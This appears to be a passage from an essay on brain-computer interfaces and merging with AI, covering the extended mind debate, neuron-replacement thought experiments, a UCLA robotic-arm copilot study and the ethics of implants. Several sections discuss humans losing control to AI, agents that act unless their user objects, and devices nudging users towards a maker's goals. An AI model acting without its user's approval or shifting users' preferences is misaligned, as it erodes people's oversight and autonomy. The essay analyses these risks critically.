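Some supporters of augmentation agree that communication isn't the main problem and want to make people more intelligent. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya compares humans with bonobos, which have similar eyes, ears and hands. The differences that matter are inside the brain, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." The comparison suggests that changing the brain's organisation could achieve much more than a faster link. Serruya proposes adding a structure with brain-like circuits that would develop alongside its host.

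*Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) proposes using electronics to connect distant areas of the same brain. Its premise is that a shortage of connections held back the evolution of intelligence, so adding more between areas involved in abstract thought might help. Kitamura considers brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In his model they raise the ceiling on consent because they add to the brain itself, but a large enough addition might change who the person is. None of these proposals has yet made a healthy person more intelligent, but they have the right aim, since an employer or an AI would have more reason to wait for a better answer.

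Adult brains may be hard to improve. Shulman points out that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which an implant in an adult would come too late to affect. Genetic changes could act earlier, but children born with them would take decades to grow up.

Many of these writers also propose slowing AI down, because they expect augmentation to take too long. In 2023 *We have to Upgrade* guessed that a useful upgrade was about 15 years away and that people would lose control of AI in about six, which would make augmentation about nine years too late. A reader who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety replied that a delay of about 20 years would be necessary. Both writers' figures are personal guesses, but anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive before good implants faces the same problem.

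Yudkowsky and Soares support augmentation as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for stopping AI research. They don't expect enhanced people to match a superintelligence, but they hope such people could help find a way out of the danger before anyone builds one. Shulman likewise thinks the main benefit would be better early decisions about AI. This aim is more modest and more believable than keeping up, because a few very good decisions could matter even if the people who made them later fell far behind.

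McConaghy thinks a slowdown in AI development would fail, since a single country or company that carried on could dominate the rest. If he is right, augmentation has to advance faster than AI, which it is badly placed to do. Augmentation could also shorten the time available because, as niplav notes, people who build more capable AI would buy the same implants as people who try to make it safe. Smarter researchers would therefore help only if those working on safety gained more.

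### When only some people have links

A faster link can give some workers an advantage over others even if it doesn't let them keep up with machines. In the worked example, a linked worker finishes in 6.6 hours, while an unlinked colleague with the same AI takes 10.6 hours. Neither can compete with a machine that needs 48 minutes, but where the job still requires a person, an employer has a strong reason to prefer the linked worker.

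Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, tried a link in 2002, when surgeons connected an electrode array to a nerve in his arm. He had already predicted that people who became cyborgs would look down on those who didn't, much as people look down on other animals. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, went further in *The Artilect War* (2005), where he wrote that he thought heavily augmented people would be artificial minds in human form, and that ordinary people might matter as little to them as insects do to us. He expected the conflict over building such minds to end in a war that killed billions.

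Nobody has tested these predictions, because no enhanced class of people exists. The war De Garis predicts is speculation about a distant technology. Warwick's expectation is easier to believe than the idea that a machine would feel contempt, because people care about rank and have often despised others over differences smaller than an implant.

Pressure to have the surgery could start well before anyone becomes superhuman. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering BCIs to speed up communication and decisions. The columnist Parmy Olson writes that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until implants like Neuralink's are ready. Olson accepts implants for patients but thinks healthy adults who want an advantage would be making a harmful trade. She worries more about children, who can't consent.

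Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one job, and the employer favours anyone with an implant. The first candidate to have the operation gets the job. If all ten have it, each is back to a one-in-ten chance, and all ten have taken the risk of brain surgery. The employer still benefits, because the work gets done faster. Each candidate may have signed the consent form freely and still have felt that refusing would end their career.

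A law could forbid employers to ask about implants, as some laws already do for genetic tests, but it would be hard to enforce if workers with implants were visibly faster. It also wouldn't protect those workers from the device's manufacturer, which might control its updates, its price and what it records. If they wanted the electrodes removed when they left the job, they would need another operation.

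## Whether a sharp line between human and artificial minds makes sense

Defenders of the boundary reply say that if people and machines are mixing anyway, "human against AI" describes a contest between two sides that are ceasing to exist. This argument doesn't depend on implants being fast. In a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad offers a hopeful version, arguing that if an AI were part of us, its aims would be tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them.

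### Day, night and dusk

This reply usually combines three claims. The borderline claim is that some minds are, or soon will be, neither clearly human nor clearly artificial. The no-difference claim is that human and artificial minds don't really differ. The no-conflict claim is that the two therefore can't come into conflict. People often argue for the borderline claim and then assume the other two, which don't follow from it.

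Dusk is neither clearly day nor clearly night. Someone who knows the exact time and the sun's position may still be unable to say which it is, because "day" and "night" are vague words, with borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Midday and midnight are still very different. To argue that they aren't, someone would have to reason that one second never turns day into night, so two seconds can't, nor three, and so on for the 43,200 seconds from noon to midnight, and conclude that midnight is day. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. They disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning, but hardly any accept the conclusion.

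People draw the line between day and night where it suits their purpose, though its exact position is always a little arbitrary. Civil twilight ends when the sun is six degrees below the horizon, roughly when outdoor work starts to need lamps. Astronomers need a darker sky, so they wait until the sun is 18 degrees below.

The no-conflict claim also fails. Suppose one village may fish a lake by day and another by night. The villages can still quarrel over the fish even though day blurs into night, and they will probably quarrel most at dusk. Even the no-difference claim wouldn't guarantee peace, since two identical villages can want the same fish, and humans have often gone to war with each other despite being alike.

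Defenders of the boundary reply therefore need an argument about aims and power, which the existence of hybrids doesn't provide. The borderline claim is much easier to defend, and its best-known defence uses the example of a man with a notebook.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players often press it just to find out whether the shape would fit. They then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the game does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button does the same job, and that being outside the skull is no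 reason to treat it differently.

In philosophy, the parity principle is the idea that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. The extended mind thesis is the broader view that tools outside the head can be literal parts of a person's mind.

The notebook example extends the thesis from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the same place. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* describes the two beliefs as having the same content but different vehicles, brain cells for her and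 paper for him. If Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief with the same brain.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of the mind even though it can get lost, because brains also fail temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness. The resource has to be generally available when its owner needs it. They also consider modules that people might one day plug into their brains, for example to hold more in short-term memory. While a module is connected, its work would be as much a part of thinking as anything else. They quote a novel by Maureen McHugh in which a character who has just unplugged can't tell "what is system and what is Zhang".

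Andy Clark has since applied the idea more widely. He argues seriously, and with much better arguments, for the point Butler made in his joke about the memory in a man's pocket-book. In his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, Clark argued that human brains are especially good at absorbing tools into their routines, so people were cyborgs long before anyone had an implant. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes building hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature.

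Unlike a notebook, a chatbot offers ideas that its user never put into it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest the word "midtended" for cognition that falls between an act a person steers from within and a process that extends outside them. For example, a writer might start a sentence and accept the ending that a model proposes. She agrees with it and may have meant something like it, but she might never have written it. Her sentence is a borderline case, and millions of people produce such cases every day without a brain implant.

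Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, goes further and treats today's language models as the current state of a merger between humans and AI, because their training text is full of human values and habits. The models do share this origin with us, but a common origin is weak evidence of common interests. Children learn their language and much of their outlook from their parents and can still oppose them.

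### Replacing neurons one at a time

Another argument for blurring the line is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces one neuron with an electronic part that receives and sends exactly the same signals, then does the same to the next. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at a million per second the operation would take about a day. The patient behaves as before throughout and ends up with no biological neurons. Hans Moravec described a similar operation in *Mind Children*, with the patient awake to report on it.

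The argument that replacing all of a brain's neurons can't end a mind, because replacing one never does, fails in the same way as the earlier argument about seconds. David Chalmers gave a stronger argument in 1995. If the finished electronic brain had no experiences, then experience must have disappeared during the operation, either all at once, when the surgeon replaced a particular neuron, or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron could end all experience. A gradual loss would mean that at some stage the patient looked at a red apple, experienced only a faint pink, and sincerely described a vivid red, although their reasoning was sound. Chalmers found both so implausible that he concluded experience would probably survive.

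The philosopher John Searle had already imagined a less cheerful version. In it, a patient is going blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice tell the doctors that everything looks fine. Nobody has performed the operation, so we can only judge which story seems more believable. Both also assume that an electronic part could copy everything that matters about a neuron, which is a lot to assume because a neuron is a living cell that keeps changing its connections.

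The thought experiment supports the claim that a mind can be a borderline case. Halfway through, the patient has 43 billion biological neurons and 43 billion electronic ones, and it would be silly to insist that they must be simply human or artificial. But existing implants add a link to the brain rather than replacing neurons, and in some proposals that link leads to an AI that already has its own aims or instructions. The surgeon's electronic parts are designed to preserve the patient's goals, so the thought experiment leaves out these separate aims or instructions, the feature of a real merger most likely to cause conflict.

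### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". Two things are coupled when they interact closely and reliably, but that doesn't make one part of the other. For example, the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it.

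They therefore ask for a "mark of the cognitive", some feature of a process that makes it thinking. They propose that thinking must involve content that isn't derived from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would. They argue that a thought about a tree gets its meaning in some other way, since nobody can decree what a set of neurons means. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as the stop sign does, so on this view the notebook isn't thinking, however often he reads it. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive, which leaves their test open to dispute.

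Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these objections fail and that minds like ours can extend into the world without any new technology. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that parity arguments in general either count far too much as part of the mind, a problem known as cognitive bloat, or leave unsettled how finely to compare the two processes, because the parity principle doesn't specify a level of detail. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory are alike in that both store an address and guide a walk, but a more detailed description would include that human memory fades, merges similar events and depends on mood, unlike a notebook.

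Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, highlights a distinction that offers a partial compromise. A system that thinks may have parts that don't think, much as a fuel tank is part of the system that moves a car but doesn't itself turn the wheels. Otto and his notebook could then be one thinking system in which only Otto thinks.

AI makes the truce harder to maintain. Adams and Aizawa supported their view by noting that brains could process language, recognise faces and drive cars, while phones, computers and CD players couldn't. Machines now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could reply that machines do them differently, which may be true. But if an AI really does think, it is more likely than a notebook to be a mind of its own, and less likely to be part of someone else's. Two people who talk all day are closely coupled but still have separate minds. The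 notebook is a persuasive example partly because it has no wants that could conflict with its user's.

### Whether the merged person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to merging with AI because it could harm the person who does it. According to Robitzki, in *Scientist*, Schneider warned in the Financial Times that it could be "suicide for the human mind". She argued that someone who added chips to become more intelligent would at some point end their own life without meaning to. She calls this "brain drain".

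Her 2019 book *Artificial You* gives fuller reasons. Nobody knows whether chips can support conscious experience. If they can't, replacing the wrong part of the brain would leave a fluent machine that isn't conscious. Even if they can, the conscious result might be a new person. Enthusiasts often answer that a person is a pattern of information, which survives as long as something runs it. But two computers could run the same pattern at once, and two separate beings can't both be the original person, so preserving the pattern isn't enough to preserve the person.

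Schneider's argument mainly concerns replacing parts of the brain, so somebody who gets an implant and keeps their whole brain has much less reason to fear it. One could also object to her talk of "a point" by saying that no single chip would be fatal, but this objection fails because a series of chips could still be fatal without an exact moment of death.

McConaghy's plan involves both, since he means the silicon part to outlive the brain. But the part that does most of the computing isn't necessarily most of the person. If the brain did 0.1 per cent of the computing but had all of the experience, the person would die with it. The silicon might still be useful, but its survival wouldn't help someone who got the implant to avoid being left behind.

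### Five ways to draw the line

A line between human and artificial could follow any of at least five features:

- *Origin:* whether a part grew with the person or somebody built it.
- *Material:* whether it is living tissue or electronics.
- *Goals:* who or what determines what the system is trying to do.
- *Removal:* what would carry on if the other part were gone.
- *Responsibility:* who answers for the act.

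The origin and material tests usually give the same result, but a brain organoid is living tissue that somebody made, and a simulated brain would be electronic with an organisation that came from a person. In all five cases below, the person is biological and grew, while the device is electronic and came from a factory, so the table covers only the other three tests.

| Case | Who sets the goal | What carries on without the person | Who answers for the act |
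|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | The user | Nothing useful | The user |
| Phone assistant | The user asks, and the company shapes the answer | The whole service | The user, for following the advice |
| Speech BCI with a language model | The user, though the model helps pick the words | Software that can write but has no message to pass on | The user, if they confirmed the sentence |
| AI copilot for a robotic arm | The user, at the level of "that block, there" | Software that can grasp but has no instruction | Unclear when the arm takes the wrong block |
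| Agent that acts unless its user objects | The user sets the task, and the agent chooses the steps | The agent, exactly as before | Probably the user, who may not know what it did |

A cochlear implant is manufactured from artificial materials, but in every other respect it is part of its human user. Without it, the user is deaf but otherwise the same person. The user decides whom to listen to and is responsible for how they act on what they hear. Some sound processors automatically reduce background noise, which is a small decision made on the user's behalf, but few people would say that the device has interests of its own.

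A phone assistant is further from being part of its user's mind than a brain implant is, even if it is more useful. Erler and Müller apply Clark's three conditions for a tool to be part of a mind: it is reliably available, its user accepts what it provides more or less automatically, and its information is easy to get at. They imagine Theodore, who always has an AI adviser on his phone and always takes its moral advice. By Clark's conditions, the adviser's moral reasoning is also Theodore's. That is hard to believe, because Theodore can only repeat the adviser's reasons, and Erler and Müller note that the argument depends on a controversial thesis. The removal test separates Theodore from the adviser more clearly, because the company's servers would go on advising everyone else if he threw away his phone.

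With a speech BCI, the uncertainty extends to individual words. In the earlier example, the woman's brain activity gave odds of three to two for "bill" over "pill", while the language model gave odds of nine to one for "pill". Taking log₂ of these odds gives the evidence in bits, about 0.6 for "bill" from her brain activity and about 3.2 for "pill" from the model, more than five times as much. Her brain activity had also ruled out thousands of other words, so the sentence was still mostly hers. But if the model had got that word wrong, she would have said something she didn't mean in a voice everyone took for her own. Whether the sentence is hers depends more on her confirming it, which Jiang treats as separate from decoding, than on the decoder's accuracy.

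Confirmation doesn't settle every question of responsibility. Erler and Müller ask whether a user should answer for a harmful command that came from their brain but began as an automatic thought. People constantly have such thoughts and usually have time to suppress them, but a fast link with no confirmation step would remove that time.

### A copilot for a robotic arm

The copilot in the table comes from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues fitted four people with a cap that records electrical activity through the scalp. Three had no impairment, and the fourth could not use his legs after a spinal cord injury. A decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while an AI copilot inferred the person's goal and helped them reach it.

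In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets and hold the cursor on each for half a second. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the unimpaired participants reached targets at 2.1 times the rate with the copilot as without it, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times the rate.

In the arm task, a camera located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the arm, which automatically picked up or put down a block once it was within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable place. The table below shows how often participants moved a single block to the correct cross. A trial ended when the user put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement.

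| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed participant also moved all four blocks in a set order, which he couldn't do without the AI co-pilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says it took him about six and a half minutes. The review gives his success rate as 93 per cent. Seven attempts can't produce that rate, so the figure presumably counts individual blocks (26 of 28 would fit) instead of complete sequences. He could also correct mistakes in this task, which helps explain why the rate is so much higher than 10 out of 32.

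These results are encouraging but come from very few people. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paralysed legs for a day but excluded them because the decoder couldn't read their attempted leg movements well enough. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the neural engineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and notes that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life. The participant with paralysed legs could still use his arms, so he was testing a method for people with worse injuries, not regaining an ability he had lost.

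The experiment's division of labour is easy to measure. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders in which to pick up four blocks and 24 ways to assign them to crosses, so there are 576 possible plans. Choosing one takes log₂ 576, or about 9.2 bits. Over six and a half minutes, that is roughly one fortieth of a bit per second. The participant's choice determined where every block went, and the software did nearly everything else, including the grasping.

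A slow person who does only a tiny share of the work can therefore still set the goal. In that case, the goals test and a count of who did most of the work give opposite answers.

The arm sometimes chose badly. In an early trial, it picked up a block that wasn't next in the sequence, and the participant had to correct the mistake. Neither his brain signals nor the software's rules obviously determine whether the mistake was his or the machine's. Nobody needs to decide that when the arm is moving wooden blocks, but a court would have to if the arm spilled a hot kettle on someone who then sued.

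### When silence counts as consent

A copilot waits for a signal from its user before it acts, but an agent can be set up to act unless the user objects. It might notify the user that it will reply to a customer, pay an invoice or cancel a subscription in ten minutes, and then do so.

When the user is slow, it matters a great deal whether the agent acts by default or waits for approval. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent proposes 200 actions a day, 1 per cent of them harmful. The user has time to check 20, chosen at random, and catches nine out of ten of the harmful ones she checks. If the agent acts unless she objects, about 1.8 harmful actions go ahead each day. If it acts only with her approval, about 0.02 do, but the 180 actions she has no time to check never happen. The user and the agent have the same abilities in both cases. This example shows why an employer in a hurry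 would choose the agent that doesn't wait, and why its user might then have very little control.

On the removal test, this agent is the clearest case of a separate system. If its user falls asleep, goes into hospital or dies, her silence looks the same as agreement, so the agent keeps working. An implant wouldn't necessarily change this, because she could receive the agent's proposals directly in her brain and still be too busy to object.

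The same choice arises in a milder form in research on assistive machines. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a trade-off between the user's autonomy and the machine's own actions, with levels ranging from only informing the user to partly autonomous movement. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* reports that systems that take over once they detect a particular brain state can outperform direct control, but that users preferred to have more control themselves. So people may value acting for themselves even when it lowers performance, and a system designed only to finish the task would not account for that.

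### Where the tests disagree

No single test puts all five cases in a sensible order. Judged by material, a cochlear implant is as artificial as an agent in a data centre. Judged by goals, an ordinary chatbot looks fairly human, because it mostly pursues whatever its current user asks for. Estep compares such a model's goals to the water in a river, because they keep changing. Judged by removal, the same chatbot is plainly separate, because it doesn't need any particular user. Responsibility depends partly on law, so a new statute could move an act from one side of the line to the other even if the minds involved stayed the same.

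The test should depend on what the line is for. For the worry that AI might find people inadequate, the tests of goals and removal matter most. A machine can sideline someone only if it can carry on without them, and it has a reason to do so only if its goals, or its owner's, no longer require them. What the machine is made of hardly matters, since a rival made entirely of living tissue could do the same.

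### AI systems linked to nobody

Even if the boundary reply is right about people with implants, and each forms a single mind with an AI, other AI systems would still exist separately. Companies already run far more AI agents than there are people with Neuralink's implant, and none of those agents is joined to anyone's brain. If everyone on Earth had an implant, companies could still start new agents that weren't linked to anyone.

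The pessimistic answer is about those unlinked systems and people without implants, and neither group is a borderline case. Hybrids would fall between them, like dusk between day and night, but adding more hybrids would not eliminate either group. To remove the unlinked systems, somebody would have to ban them or make them unprofitable, and inventing a good implant would not by itself do either.

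Estep argues that people could lose control even while the boundary blurs. He thinks companies and governments already do for their AI systems much of what theorists feared the systems would do for themselves. They protect the systems from attack, improve them, and acquire computing power and energy for them. The owners do this for their own reasons, but the systems end up making a growing share of important decisions. In his account, control passes to AI gradually, even if the AI never seeks it.

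He nevertheless recommends continuing the merger as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. This recommendation is less convincing than his diagnosis. If control moves because owners find it convenient to delegate, linked owners will find it convenient too, perhaps more so. A link might help if the law required a linked person's agreement before a system made certain decisions, but the benefit would come mostly from that requirement, which could also apply to someone using a keyboard.

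### Influence from the machine to the person

A closer link also lets the machine change the person. Strad hoped that a merged AI would take on human aims, but the person might take on the machine's instead. If the two ended up agreeing, an observer couldn't tell from that alone which of them had changed.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let x be what the person wants and y what the machine's settings favour, both as numbers on the same scale. Each week the person moves a fraction a of the way towards the machine, and the machine moves a fraction b of the way towards the person. The quantity bx + ay stays constant as they do this, so they eventually agree on

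(bx₀ + ay₀) / (a + b),

where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values. For example, a person wants to spend 30 minutes a day with an assistant, and its maker has tuned it to aim for 120. If the person shifts by 3 per cent of the gap each week and the assistant by 1 per cent, they settle at 97.5 minutes. No conflict remains, and the maker has got three quarters of what it wanted.

Real preferences aren't single numbers, and people can notice the drift and resist. A person with firm views has a small a, and a well-designed assistant has a large b. But frequent contact gives both the person and the assistant more opportunities to shift, and the company controls b. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. With links that write into the brain, hackers might also steal brain data, take over a device the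 brain operates or control what the brain receives.

Under the extended mind thesis, the better a device qualifies as part of someone's mind, the easier that person is to mislead through it, because one of Clark's conditions is that the user accepts the tool's output with little scrutiny. Someone who changed "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook would send him to the wrong street and, on Clark and Chalmers's view, would directly alter his beliefs. Inga, who relies on her own memory, might question a stranger who told her the museum had moved.

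An AI can also influence people by taking over reasoning they would otherwise do themselves. *The extended hollowed mind* distinguishes chatbots from calculators and search engines because a chatbot can combine evidence and arguments into a view. Users who always leave that work to it may never build up the knowledge that deep reasoning requires. If so, a link meant to keep people worth consulting could leave them still approving the conclusions but with less to add.

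### What a gradual boundary changes

The borderline claim still has practical consequences, because people with brain implants share some interests with their machines that other people don't. Casey Harrell, who has talked through his implant for thousands of hours, has a strong interest in its software being maintained and secure, and in language models staying legal. Any policy that simply set people against AI would harm him. For example, a ban on language models could leave him with a decoder that can't reliably tell similar words apart.

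These shared interests are narrow. Harrell needs his own decoder to work, but he gains nothing when an unrelated AI agent takes over somebody's job. The dependence is also mostly on the user's side. Users of the Argus II retinal implant found this out around 2020, when its American maker, Second Sight, stopped supporting the device while it was still in their eyes.

Borderline cases matter most in law. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, burning it is closer to injuring him than to damaging his property. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the extended mind thesis would mean for a right against interference with one's mind. Such a right might cover a speech implant, and perhaps a phone. *Mind Everywhere* argues more broadly that future cyborgs and other composite beings won't fit the categories of human or machine, and that ethics and law need a better framework.

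That framework could use several lines for different purposes, and courts could rule on individual cases without a general theory of where a human ends. A court might treat a cochlear implant as part of the body if someone rips it out, but as a product if it overheats. It might treat the words from a speech BCI as testimony only if the user confirmed them.

Builders could also use the removal test as a design goal, by making machines that can't continue without a particular person. The owner of such a machine would have a reason to keep that person alive, informed and willing, much as Butler expected machines to look after the people who fuelled them. The robotic arm in Los Angeles needed its user's nine bits in this way. But an engineer could remove the need in an afternoon by having the software choose the blocks itself, and the arm would almost certainly finish sooner.
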